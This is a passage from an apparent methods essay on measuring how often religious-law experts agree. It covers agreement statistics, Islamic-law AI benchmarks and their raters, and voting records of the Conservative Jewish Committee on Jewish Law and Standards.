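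weight = 1 − (distance between the two answers / largest possible distance)²

On a five-point scale, answers one step apart get a credit of 0.94, two steps 0.75, three steps 0.44 and four steps nothing.

Such weights assume that all steps are the same size, which is doubtful in law. The step from "disliked" to "forbidden" turns an act into a sin, a more serious change than the step from "recommended" to "permitted". Researchers should therefore ask jurists to set the weights before anyone sees the ratings, and should also report unweighted agreement.

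The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical marks, such as a score from 1 to 5 for the quality of an answer's reasoning. For a panel that stands for a wider population of experts, it is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) has its own version of the prevalence effect. Suppose the variance between answers is 1.0 because they differ widely in quality, and the variance from all other sources totals 0.5. The ICC is then 0.67. If nearly all the answers are good and the variance between them is only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.17, even though the raters are just as consistent.

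The table follows James's overview, with some additions.

| Measure | Number of raters | Missing ratings | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or averaged over pairs | Possible if one counts only the available pairs | Unordered |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Unordered (weighted version: ordered) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | No | Unordered |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Unordered, ordered or numerical |
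| AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Yes | AC1 unordered, AC2 ordered |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Yes, in some versions | Numerical |

### A legal study in which the coefficients disagree

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), a study of Italian tax law, contains a real version of the invented example. The study used the language model DeepSeek V3 to break court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with PhDs in tax law checked the results. After writing guidelines together and practising on 20 judgments, they independently assessed a second set of 20, the same for both experts. Both accepted 28 extracted issues as present in these judgments, and they rated several features of each issue from 1 to 5.

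The experts gave identical marks between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the feature, and AC2 never fell below 0.93, but the kappa values were very different.

| Feature | Identical marks | AC2 | Kappa (quadratic weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How general the issue is | 64.3% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Outcome | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |

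The experts gave identical marks more often for the summary's form than for its generality, but kappa is much lower for form. Piccioli and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence effect, since nearly every summary got a 4 or a 5. They call kappa "unstable and not informative on its own" in such data and rely on AC2.

The published averages and percentages fit only one pattern of marks for the summaries' form. Both experts gave 22 of the 28 summaries a 5. One expert marked four of the others down to 4, and the second did the same to the remaining two. The AC2 is 0.98 because their marks were so close, but kappa is negative because they never marked down the same summary.

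AC2 with quadratic weights can also be high when two experts never give the same mark. If one expert had given all 28 summaries a 5 and the other had given them all a 4, AC2 would still have been 0.88. An AC2 of 0.93 on this scale is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The task was also close to attribution, because the experts compared summaries with a judgment in which a court had already decided the issue. Their agreement is a poor guide to how often two jurists would give the same ruling on a question that nobody has decided.

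### Conditional rulings and "no ruling yet"

All these measures need a fixed list of possible answers, but jurists often give conditional rulings that don't fit a simple list. If researchers offer "it depends" as a single option, two jurists who attach different conditions will count as agreeing. If they instead treat each conditional answer as a separate category, jurists who agree on most situations will count as disagreeing completely.

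It is better to write out the situations and ask for a ruling on each. In the ablution example, a Hanafi and a Maliki would then count as agreeing on one of the two kinds of touch, rather than as simply opposed. *Multi-Label Agreement* deals with a related problem, raters attaching several labels to one item, and its approach may help where researchers can't list the situations in advance.

"No ruling yet" should be a category too. Suppose ten jurists consider a new case, and five say they cannot rule yet, four permit the act and one forbids it. If "no ruling yet" counts as an answer, 16 of the 45 pairs of jurists agree, or 36%. If the researcher treats those five answers as missing, 6 of the remaining 10 pairs agree, or 60%. Jurists will presumably withhold rulings most often on new cases, so dropping these answers would hide the decline in agreement that the hypothesis predicts for those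 cases.

Two jurists who both withhold a ruling agree that the question is open, but a believer who asked them would still have no answer. A study should therefore report how many jurists ruled and how often those who ruled agreed. "The question doesn't give enough facts" needs its own category because it points to a badly written item. Only skipped items should count as missing data. These extra categories don't belong on the ordered scale from obligatory to forbidden, so researchers who use weights should give them no partial credit. The list of options should also be the same at every level, since raters who have more options have more ways to differ.

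### How to test for a decline

The same raters should answer items at every level. If one panel answered the settled questions and another the new cases, any difference in agreement could come from the raters rather than the questions. Separate panels also make the results noisier. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used existing human ratings to simulate comparisons of two AI models. In one dataset, each batch of 20 social media comments had its own group of raters. When the simulation took these groups into account, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

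Balanced answer keys remove most of the prevalence effect. On settled questions, researchers can ensure that half of the AI answers shown to raters are wrong. New cases have no key, but for each yes-or-no question the researcher can write two opposite answers, such as "an AI system may issue fatwas" and "an AI system may not issue fatwas", and toss a coin to decide which one the whole panel sees. Even if every jurist holds the same view, about half of the answers shown will match it. When both raters say "correct" half the time, kappa and AC1 both equal 2Pₒ − 1, so the choice between the two statistics no longer matters.

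Each result also needs a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the older variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which popular software includes, is invalid for this purpose. The bootstrap is safer. A computer draws items at random from each level, with repetition, until it has as many as the original study. It draws raters in the same way and uses the same drawn raters at every level. It then recalculates the difference in agreement between levels. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. If the computer draws a rater twice, it should leave out the comparison of that rater with himself, which would always show agreement. Versions of one question should stay together in the draw, much as Piccioli and colleagues resampled whole judgments with all their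 issues.

Resampling raters as well as items makes the interval reflect the uncertainty that comes from having few raters. Pandita and colleagues tested this on 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, a comparison of accuracy gave a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation did not account for who had rated what, and 0.045 when it resampled both items and raters. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.) Leaving out the raters made the result look much more secure than it was. With only four or five jurists, even the bootstrap includes too few people to show how much other jurists might differ.

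*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* offers a ready-made test of whether AC1 is equal across groups of items. But it doesn't look for a steady decline, and AC1 can itself change when the share of correct answers does. A mixed-effects model is more flexible. This is a regression that gives each item and each rater a tendency of its own, in addition to the effects under study. One suitable version predicts whether raters j and k agree on item i:

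log-odds of agreement = b₀ + b₁ × dispute + b₂ × distance + b₃ × difficulty + b₄ × same school + item i + rater j + rater k

Coders scored each item for dispute and distance before the ratings began. A negative b₂ means that, among equally disputed and equally hard items, agreement falls as cases move away from the inherited texts. For example, if each step of distance halved the odds of agreement, 90% agreement on questions the texts address would fall to 82% on cases with a close precedent and 69% on cases without one. To test whether jurists of the same school still agree more often on cases without precedent, researchers could add a term that lets the effect of a shared school vary with distance.

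The dispute scores should enter the model as categories, because agreement may be lowest in the middle of the scale and a straight line would miss that. Scores of "unknown" are harder to handle because they will occur almost entirely among cases without a close precedent, where the model can't separate novelty from unrecorded dispute. The cleanest comparison is between questions that the texts address and cases with a close precedent. Each rater also appears in many pairs, and the rater terms account for only part of the resulting dependence, so the bootstrap remains a useful check.

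### How many items and raters?

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items need human review. Older rules of thumb cover only a single coefficient. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* took a figure of 59 scans, for a test against a kappa of 0.50, from a published table. A comparison between levels usually needs more cases.

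By a rough calculation, a study with two raters needs about 37 items at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 94% to 70%. It needs about 200 items per level to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, and more than 400 for a fall from 95% to 90%. If two experts agreed on 70% of new cases in general, their agreement on the 12 new cases in IslamicLegalBench could easily be 25 points too high or too low.

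More raters help because each item then provides more pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they add less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Pandita and colleagues summarise their earlier study of five datasets with unordered answers, in which extra raters per item improved reliability more than extra items did. About 1,000 ratings, with more than ten per item, were enough to capture the full spread of answers, which could mean 90 items with 11 raters each. Repeating this at five levels of settledness would take 450 items, and a jurist who spent ten minutes on each would need 75 hours. The raters in these studies were mostly members of the public judging things like offensive comments, so the figures may not carry over to trained jurists.

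For numerical marks, researchers often use the Spearman–Brown formula. If two single raters' marks have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*PainterBench* (2026) uses r to plan how many people should rate drawings for creativity. In an earlier collection of drawings r was 0.39, so five raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.75. Harder judgements need many more raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), whose raters scored the meanings of words, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for words shown alone and 25 to 29 for words shown in context.

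This formula can help to plan the reasoning task, where an average mark makes sense, but it shouldn't be used to set the size of a panel that gives rulings. The average of "permitted" and "forbidden" isn't a ruling, and a large panel's average can be very stable even if its members disagree as much as ever.

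## How well do experts agree when they check AI answers on religious law?

Several teams that test AI systems on Islamic law have had people check the answers or the questions, and have published how well those people agreed. Most of the agreement coefficients lie between 0.51 and 0.89. These figures are very little help in judging whether agreement falls on less settled questions, because few studies both report a coefficient and identify their raters as jurists or scholars. Almost none of the raters gave a ruling of their own.

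### Checking AI answers against a reference

For FiqhQA, two people checked AI answers in Arabic and two checked answers in English. Each pair saw 48 answers, 12 for each of the four Sunni schools, next to the reference answer for that school. The raters marked each AI answer as correct or incorrect and scored it from 1 (entirely wrong) to 3 (fully correct and complete). Atif and colleagues report agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.82 for English and 0.69 for Arabic. By the usual convention, 0.8 or more is reliable, and values from 0.667 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The researchers call the raters' verdicts "expert judgments" but don't state whether the raters had any training in law.

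The gap between the two languages may be chance. If the alphas refer to the yes-or-no marks and about half the answers were correct, 48 answers give a margin of error of roughly 0.16 either way for English and 0.20 for Arabic. If the gap is real, one possible cause is that more of the Arabic answers were half right. When Atif and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the whole test, it gave the middle score to a larger share of Arabic answers than English ones for five of the six AI systems. For GPT-4o's own answers, the share was 38% in English and 53% in Arabic.

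Raters can disagree more easily about half-right answers, and not always over the law. An AI system may state the school's position correctly and then add relevant but unrequested details. Atif and colleagues note that their scheme can give such an answer a 2, although one could argue for a 3. Raters who differ on this will disagree even if they know the same law.

The lowest figure comes from IslamicFaithQA, where Bhatia and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 between raters. The raters labelled AI answers to 200 questions, balanced between Arabic and English, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The human labels matched those of an AI judge 79% of the time, but this percentage is not comparable to kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If the raters marked between 30% and 50% of the answers correct and nearly all the rest incorrect, a kappa of 0.51 means that they agreed on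 about 76% to 79% of answers. The AI judge may therefore have agreed with the humans about as often as they agreed with each other.

Bilingual professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, hired through an outside company, labelled the questions' difficulty and topic. Bhatia and colleagues do not describe the people who rated the 200 answers. The test also covers subjects such as creed and the Prophet's biography. Its two largest categories, inheritance law and jurisprudence, make up 44% of the questions.

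One of the published examples suggests why raters agree so little even though every question has one accepted answer. The question is when the time for the dawn prayer begins, and the reference answer, which no jurist disputes, is "at true dawn". One AI system answered that it begins at dawn, but then explained dawn as the time of sunrise. The AI judge reasonably marked this incorrect, since the time for that prayer ends at sunrise. But a rater who reads quickly will see the word "dawn" and pass the answer, and a lenient one might decide that the first half is good enough.

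A third set of answers comes from *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of Arabic financial knowledge. It combines ordinary accounting and business questions with fatwas on money and the standards of AAOIFI, an organisation that sets rules for Islamic banks. Two people, described in the paper as "expert Arabic annotators", scored 200 AI answers from 0 to 10, giving credit for matching the reference answer and keeping its conditions. Kappa was 0.84 after the scores were converted to whole numbers. But the 200 answers came from three tasks, one of which asked for the causes of events in financial reports and didn't involve religious law. *SAHM* gives no separate kappa for the two religious tasks.

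### Checking the questions

For another part of SAHM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned 2,000 questions and answers from online fatwa archives into multiple-choice items. Two other raters, both native Arabic speakers, then judged whether each item tested the same ruling as the original fatwa, whether the option marked correct matched it, and whether the wrong options were plausible. Their kappa was 0.89.

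The instructions defined the right answer as the one in the fatwa, so a rater who thought the mufti had got the law wrong was still supposed to approve the item. The figure also comes from a pilot phase, after which the two raters discussed their disagreements and one of them checked the remaining items alone.

The highest kappa in SAHM is 0.96, for experts in Islamic finance who checked whether software had correctly transcribed scanned pages of the AAOIFI standards. The errors they found were mostly in spacing, punctuation and vowel marks.

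Before releasing IslamicTurathBench, Gaben and colleagues ran AI systems on its 3,465 questions and flagged 462 that showed signs of trouble, such as low scores from two strong models or a large difference between the marks of two AI judges. A panel of experts reviewed all the flagged questions, corrected 112 and left 350 unchanged. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81, though the article doesn't give the number of raters. Since the panel saw only flagged questions, its members might have agreed more, or less, on a random sample.

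The corrections are more informative than the coefficient. Of the 112 questions, 82 needed clearer wording and 78 needed a changed reference answer (many needed both). Twelve multiple-choice questions had the wrong option marked as correct. Professors had reviewed the questions in their own fields before this audit, so some scholars approved answers that scholars later changed. Nobody in the audit rechecked the 3,003 questions that the AI systems hadn't flagged. When an AI answer differs from the reference answer, the reference may be wrong.

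In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) relied on one scholar, a professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo, to review 213 of the test's 4,000 questions on law. The professor approved 207, asked for minor changes to three and rejected three, two of which credited a ruling to the wrong school. The 97% approval rate came after several AI models had checked the material against its source book and filtered out failures. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that using a single reviewer limits what one can conclude. A second professor might have approved the same 207 questions or objected to a different six, so this review cannot measure agreement between experts.

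### When professors answer the questions themselves

Only one of these studies had scholars answer questions without a reference in front of them. Gaben and colleagues gave three professors of Islamic Studies 148 questions from IslamicTurathBench. The professors had 72 hours, were paid for three working days, and could not consult books, search engines or anyone else. The questions covered all seven subjects in the test, including jurisprudence, so each professor also answered questions outside their speciality.

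| Type of question | Number | Professors' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 46 | 0.884 |
| Open question about a supplied passage | 60 | 0.632 |
| Open question from memory | 42 | 0.748 |
| All | 148 | 0.754 |

These scores measure accuracy, or how closely the professors matched the reference answers, not how often they matched each other. Accuracy limits the possible rates of agreement, but the range can be wide. If all three professors answered every multiple-choice question, the published average of 0.884 means they got 122 of 138 answers right and 16 wrong. That average is consistent with pairs of professors agreeing 77% of the time, if each mistake fell on a different question, or 99% of the time, if they nearly always made the same mistakes on the same few questions.

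Gaben and colleagues also calculated the professors' average scores at the beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, but they put these in a data file rather than the article. These scores also measure accuracy, and the levels don't track how settled the law is. The article does give the ten AI systems' scores by level, which fall from 0.82 for beginner questions to 0.67 for advanced ones. This decline shows that AI systems make more mistakes on material that students meet later, not that experts agree less about it.

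The professors did worse with a passage in front of them than from memory, which is odd if the scores reflect knowledge. The AI systems mostly did best on these questions. AI judges marked the open answers and deducted points for anything incomplete, so a busy professor who wrote one correct sentence where the reference lists three points would lose marks. This may explain part of the low score. An expert's answer can therefore differ from the reference because the expert was brief, didn't know the law, or took a different view of it.

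### Why the figures don't form a trend

The table brings the main results together.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Not described | Whether an AI answer matches the reference | 200 | Kappa 0.51 |
| Atif and colleagues, Arabic | Two, qualifications not stated | Whether an AI answer matches a school's position | 48 | Alpha 0.69 |
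| Atif and colleagues, English | Two, qualifications not stated | The same | 48 | Alpha 0.82 |
| Gaben and colleagues, audit | Expert panel, number not stated | Whether a flagged question needs correction | 462 | Alpha 0.81 |
| Elbadry and colleagues, answers | Two "expert Arabic annotators" | How well an AI answer matches the reference | 200 | Kappa 0.84 |
| Elbadry and colleagues, questions | Two native Arabic speakers | Whether a question matches its fatwa | Pilot part of 2,000 | Kappa 0.89 |
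| Gaben and colleagues, panel | Three professors | The questions themselves | 148 | Average score 0.754, no agreement figure |
| Abdelaal and colleagues | One professor | Whether a question is sound | 213 | 207 approved |

If we ignore the differences between these studies, agreement appears to rise as the law becomes less settled. The coefficients are 0.51 for questions with one answer grounded in the texts, 0.69 and 0.82 for the established positions of the four schools, and 0.89 for modern fatwas on finance.

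That conclusion would be wrong, because in most of these studies the raters compared one text with another. Once a mufti has answered a question about a new kind of contract, checking a multiple-choice item against that answer is no harder than checking one against a thirteenth-century manual.

The teams also tried to keep legal disagreement out of their questions. IslamicFaithQA leaves out disputed cases, and IslamicTurathBench ties them to a named source, author or school. SAHM's raters were to reject any item that mixed schools in a way that confused the ruling, and a final audit removed the 5% of items that didn't fit their fatwas. These choices make sense for scoring an AI system, where a question that divides competent jurists is a defect, but a study of how settled rulings are needs such questions.

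Even coefficients with the same name aren't comparable, because the raters did different tasks. IslamicFaithQA's raters chose among three labels, while SAHM's raters gave marks out of ten in one task and judged items as relevant or not in another. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If about 95% of the multiple-choice items in SAHM's pilot were sound, as in the later audit, a kappa of 0.89 would mean the raters agreed on about 99% of items.

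The panels are also small. Every study that states the number of raters behind an agreement coefficient on law used two, so the coefficient describes those two people more than jurists in general. The share of law questions is small too. If the 148 questions in IslamicTurathBench's panel were spread evenly over seven subjects and three levels, there were only about seven law questions at each level.

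The figures are still useful as a baseline for the attribution task. Agreement ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 on questions from which the authors had tried to remove legal disputes. If a future study found an alpha of 0.85 on settled questions and 0.70 on new cases, the drop would be well within the range that marking rules, unclear wording and the choice of raters can produce without any dispute about law. Researchers would have to hold these factors constant before attributing the drop to novelty.

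### The missing study

There is no known study in which one panel of qualified jurists rated questions graded by how settled the law is and the researchers reported agreement for each grade. One could still exist in a seminary journal or an unpublished thesis. Tests of AI systems don't provide a substitute. Gaben and colleagues compare IslamicTurathBench with seven other Islamic tests and list whether each sorts its questions by scholarly demand. Four of the seven don't, and the other three grade by difficulty, which isn't the same as how settled the law is.

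The five teams also didn't ask muftis to write their own rulings on contemporary questions and then compare the rulings. SAHM comes closest in subject, since its fatwas answer modern Muslims' questions about loans, investments and insurance, but each item keeps only one mufti's answer. To learn how often muftis agree, a researcher would have to send several of them the same question without showing them each other's replies.

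All five tests concern Islam, so they don't show how well rabbis would agree on an AI system's answer about electricity on the Sabbath, for example, or canon lawyers on an answer about annulling a marriage. Canon lawyers might agree more often, because a single code and a hierarchy of courts bind them, but there are no figures here to test this.

### What could be reanalysed

FiqhQA is the most promising of the existing datasets because its sample entry has a field that records whether the schools agree on the question. With the raters' individual scores, we could test whether raters agree more on questions where the schools agree than on questions where they differ. Atif and colleagues published the questions and reference answers, but their article doesn't mention releasing the human scores. Even with those scores, the comparison would be very imprecise, because there are only 12 questions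 per school in each language. It would also measure agreement on attribution, not on rulings.

Gaben and colleagues withheld the professors' individual answers to protect their privacy, but released the list of 148 questions and the panel's average score for every combination of subject, level and type of question. These averages show some of the agreement. If the average for a group of multiple-choice questions is 1, all three professors chose the correct option every time. If a group contains a single question and the average is 0.67, one professor chose differently from the other two. There are 46 multiple-choice questions and up to 21 groups, so single-question groups probably exist. Coders could also grade the law questions for dispute and distance, since the full text is public, but there are only about 21.

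The questions in IslamicFaithQA and SAHM are also public. A researcher could remove the reference answers from either set and give the questions to a new panel of jurists, which would change the task from matching text to making rulings.

IslamicMMLU contains 800 questions that would suit such a panel even better. Each asks for the ruling on a topic without naming a school and offers four options, one correct for each Sunni school. Abdelaal and colleagues used the questions to find out which school AI systems tend to favour. If jurists answered them, their choices would show how often jurists agree within a school and across schools. But the questions come from a book on the four schools' established positions, so few if any involve new cases. Access is also an obstacle, because Abdelaal and colleagues list the test as available only through its leaderboard, where people submit AI systems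 for scoring.

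## Do religious-law bodies divide more often on new questions?

Some religious bodies issue rulings on legal questions by vote and publish the results. The voters discuss each question first, so they are not independent raters.

The most useful record comes from the Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, which sets legal policy for Conservative Judaism. This movement treats Jewish law as binding but changes it more readily than Orthodox rabbis do.

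### How the committee votes

According to the Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis, the committee has twenty-five rabbis who vote, and five lay representatives and a cantor who do not. When a rabbi or an arm of the movement poses a question, members write responsa, usually called papers. Subcommittees discuss each paper, and the full committee usually hears it at two meetings. A paper with six votes in favour becomes an official position, however many members oppose it. Members can attach dissents, but these have no official status, and each local rabbi still decides for his or her own community.

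With 25 voters, four incompatible papers could each be approved with six votes, even if nobody voted for more than one. Approval alone is therefore weak evidence of agreement, but the committee also publishes the vote count and usually the voters' names.

### Votes on seven questions

Three of the votes below concern homosexuality. *Homosexuality Revisited* (Roth, 2006) argued for keeping the existing prohibition on homosexual acts. *Homosexuality, Human Dignity & Halakhah* (Dorff, Nevins and Reisner, 2006) argued for lifting most of it. *Same-Sex Attraction and Halakhah* (Levy, 2006) supported much the same policy as Roth's paper.

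The other votes concern newer questions. *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat* (Nevins 2012) covers electricity on the Sabbath (*Shabbat* in Hebrew), when Jewish law forbids many kinds of work. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins 2019) addresses several questions, including whether a robot could perform a religious duty. Nevins also gives the vote on meat grown from animal cells. *Electric Cars on Shabbat* (Fine and Leff 2023) permits driving an electric car on the Sabbath within limits. The journalist John Kunza reported the vote on livestreaming services, and the Rabbinical Assembly announced the vote on COVID-19 measures.

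The last column shows percent agreement, calculated with the pair formula and counting abstention as a third answer. The levels are provisional because a coder who has not seen the votes should assign them.

| Question and paper | Date | Level | For–against–abstaining | Pairs that voted alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual acts: keep the prohibition (Roth) | December 2006 | 1 | 13–8–4 | 37% |
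| Homosexual acts: lift most of it (Dorff and colleagues) | December 2006 | 1 | 13–12–0 | 48% |
| Homosexual acts: keep the prohibition (Levy) | December 2006 | 1 | 6–8–11 | 33% |
| Electrical devices on the Sabbath | May 2012 | 4 | 17–2–2 | 66% |
| Livestreaming on the Sabbath and holidays | 2020 | 4 | 19–3–3 | 59% |
| Masks, distancing and other COVID-19 measures | 2021 | 4 | 18–0–0 | 100% |
| Electric cars on the Sabbath: permit (Fine and Leff) | June 2023 | 4 | 10–6–5 | 33% |
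| Electric cars on the Sabbath: forbid | 2023 | 4 | Passed, "a very similar margin" | Unknown |
| Meat grown from animal cells | November 2017 | 5 | 21–1 | 91% |
| Artificial intelligence | June 2019 | 5 | 18–0–0 | 100% |

These votes run against the hypothesis. The rabbis agreed almost completely on the two questions furthest from precedent and split almost evenly on the oldest one. But a non-random sample of seven questions can't establish a trend in either direction.

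The range within level 4 is more informative. The COVID-19 measures and electric cars were both new cases with a close precedent, yet the committee was unanimous on the COVID-19 measures and badly divided on electric cars. In the pandemic case, Elliot Dorff and Susan Grossman concluded from the duty to preserve life and health that Jews must follow the measures that public health authorities recommend. No voter disputed how that duty applied.

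The precedent for electric cars was disputed. In 1950 the committee had allowed Jews to drive to synagogue on the Sabbath if they had no other way to get there. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the Conservative movement in Israel rejected that ruling entirely, and its British counterpart has never permitted driving on the Sabbath. The Forward notes that the committee had also accepted some use of electricity on the Sabbath in 2012, so two precedents favoured permission, but the vote was still deeply divided. Mordecai Schwartz and Chaim Weiner, who wrote the paper against electric cars, argued that the 1950 ruling was wrong.

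The two questions are about equally far from the older texts, but one of them reopened a 73-year-old argument. Only a separate score for dispute would record that difference.

### The same ten rabbis on two questions

The committee's membership changes, so two votes may differ because different people voted. Readers can check this from the published names for the votes on artificial intelligence and electric cars.

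Ten rabbis voted on both the paper on artificial intelligence in 2019 and Fine and Leff's paper in 2023. All ten supported the first, but on the second four voted in favour, three voted against and three abstained. The share of pairs that voted alike fell from 100% to 27%. Because the same people voted both times, a change of members can't explain the drop among these ten.

The first question was also less settled. Nevins wrote in 2019 that authorities on Jewish law had barely engaged with the ethics of intelligent machines. If a lack of precedent were the main cause of division, these ten rabbis should have divided in 2019.

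But the two papers addressed different kinds of questions. Fine and Leff ruled on something a congregant might do every Saturday morning, while Nevins surveyed the field and offered three conclusions that he hoped could serve as models for later topics. A rabbi can support general guidance about robots and still disagree with a colleague on most of the practical cases it covers, and the vote on Nevins's paper didn't require anyone to change a weekly routine. A fairer comparison would require asking the same ten rabbis a specific question, such as whether a robot may carry out a particular religious duty.

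### How an old prohibition split the committee

The 2006 question was an old one. Leviticus forbids intercourse between men, and the medieval authorities on both sides of the committee's argument also forbade other homosexual intimacy. Maimonides thought this wider ban was biblical, while Nachmanides thought it came from the rabbis.

That old disagreement mattered because a biblical prohibition is harder to set aside than a rabbinic one. Nevins (2006) recounts in *Living Law* that he and his co-authors followed Nachmanides and limited the biblical prohibition to anal sex. They then suspended the rabbinic ban for people whose only other option was celibacy, based on a Talmudic principle that human dignity can override certain prohibitions.

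Roth rejected both steps. He replied that the verses aren't necessarily limited to anal sex, that an early rabbinic commentary reads the Bible as banning all homosexual intimacy, and that Maimonides and later authorities agreed. He thought that even if Nachmanides was right, an appeal to dignity could not support a permanent change of policy.

This makes old questions harder to grade. A coder who looked only at rulings would have found no dissent among these medieval authorities and given the question a dispute score of 0. The disagreement was about how much authority the ban had, and it mattered only when someone wanted to suspend the ban. Coders should therefore record known disputes about the basis of a ruling, even where jurists agree on the ruling itself.

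The committee had already voted on the subject in March 1992, when it adopted a statement of policy on gay and lesbian Jews by 19 votes to 3, with one abstention. In a later paper on whether to change that statement, Roth insisted that the law, the science and the morality had all stayed the same since then and that only the public ferment had grown. The two votes were on different texts, but the share of pairs of members who voted alike fell from 69% in 1992 to 48% on the paper by Dorff and colleagues. Disagreement can evidently grow even on an old question that the inherited texts address directly.

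### What a yes vote measures

A rabbi votes on a whole paper, including its arguments, and may vote yes even when he or she would rule differently.

In 2006, Roth's paper and the one by Dorff and colleagues each got 13 votes from a committee of 25, so somebody had voted for both. Nevins had the impression that this rabbi wanted the movement to give the two positions equal support. The lists of names also show that one of the rabbis who voted for the paper by Dorff and colleagues voted for Levy's, although Levy's kept the prohibition.

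Members also withheld votes from papers whose rulings they probably accepted. Of the 13 rabbis who supported Roth, five voted for Levy and eight abstained. Levy also argued that gay and lesbian Jews should have the chance to try therapy, and perhaps some of Roth's supporters disliked this. The eight abstentions lower the measured agreement even though the two papers led to much the same policy.

The vote on electric cars has similar problems. Two rabbis voted for both the paper that permitted driving them on the Sabbath and the paper that opposed it, and Dorff and Barton (2023) explained why in *Concurring Opinion for the Two Teshuvot on Driving Electric Cars on Shabbat*. Dorff thought that the papers suited different circumstances and audiences, and he has avoided driving on the Sabbath since his teens. Schwartz abstained on the permissive paper, but he had co-written the opposing one, so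 his abstention was not a sign of indecision.

Nevins and Micah Peltz wrote in a joint opinion published by the Rabbinical Assembly that they voted differently on that paper despite similar reactions to its arguments. Two experts with similar reasoning can still vote in opposite ways, because a vote turns a slight preference into a yes or a no.

The papers were also closer than the vote suggests. The Rabbinical Assembly's *Conservative Movement Issues Conflicting Opinions on Driving Electric Cars* (2023) reports that all four authors agreed that driving an electric car is not one of the kinds of work the law forbids outright, that driving one for purposes unrelated to the Sabbath violates a lesser rabbinic restriction, and that an emergency can override this restriction. They disagreed on whether regular trips for Sabbath purposes, such as going to synagogue, can also override it. A researcher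 who asked them about driving to a shopping centre, to a hospital in an emergency and to synagogue would presumably have found agreement on the first two.

### Disputed rulings in Islamic finance

Islamic law has nothing quite like this record of named votes, but SAHM, the test of Arabic financial knowledge, offers indirect evidence. Elbadry and colleagues counted how many of its 2,000 fatwa questions involve a serious dispute between schools. They counted a question as disputed if its reference answer, taken from a published fatwa, includes materially different rulings, such as one school permitting what another forbids. They did not count differences in evidence alone.

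| Topic | Questions | Disputed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukuk (investment certificates) | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Takaful (Islamic insurance) | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Zakat (obligatory almsgiving) | 792 | 173 | 22% |
| Gharar (excessive uncertainty in a contract) | 149 | 20 | 13% |
| Ijara (leasing) | 102 | 12 | 12% |
| Murabaha (sale at cost plus an agreed profit) | 234 | 20 | 9% |
| Maysir (gambling) | 64 | 6 | 9% |
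| Riba (usury) | 407 | 32 | 8% |

Elbadry and colleagues count 289 disputed questions, or 14.4% of the total, but the rows in this list add up to only 275 disputes in 1,792 questions. The other 14 disputes are presumably among the 208 questions on endowments and two kinds of partnership, which are in the dataset but missing from the list. Elbadry and colleagues also report some disagreement between schools on 26% of all questions, so only a little over half of those disagreements were serious enough to be counted.

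At first sight the table supports the hypothesis. Sukuk and takaful, both modern instruments, have the highest shares of disputes. Together they have 12 disputes in 44 questions (27%), compared with 263 in 1,748 (15%) for the other six topics. A gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in thirty or forty.

The result is uncertain, however. Zakat is one of the oldest topics in Islamic law, yet 22% of its questions are disputed, which Elbadry and colleagues attribute to different methods of calculation. The gap between that and the modern group's 27% could easily be chance, because the modern group has only 44 questions. With so few questions, the data are compatible with a true share of disputed questions from 15% to 42% for takaful and from 10% to 70% for sukuk.

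The comparison also depends on whether murabaha and ijara count as modern. Both are old contracts, but Islamic banks now use them to finance purchases and to offer leases that end in ownership. If we move both to the modern group, it has 44 disputes in 380 questions (12%), and the classical group has 231 in 1,412 (16%). This reverses the order, and the new gap is also larger than chance would usually produce.

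Topics are a poor measure of novelty. A question about zakat, an old topic, may concern shares in a technology company, and a question about riba may concern an ordinary loan between neighbours. Coders would have to score how far each question is from settled rulings.

The count also depends on which disputes muftis mention. A mufti who writes only "this is forbidden" leaves no record of any dispute. Muftis may find it easier to mention disagreement on old questions, where the manuals list the rival opinions, than on a new insurance product. If so, the table understates disputes over modern instruments. Eight of the 13 fatwa archives are Saudi, including those of several individual scholars, and a different set of muftis might mention different disputes.

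### What these records leave out

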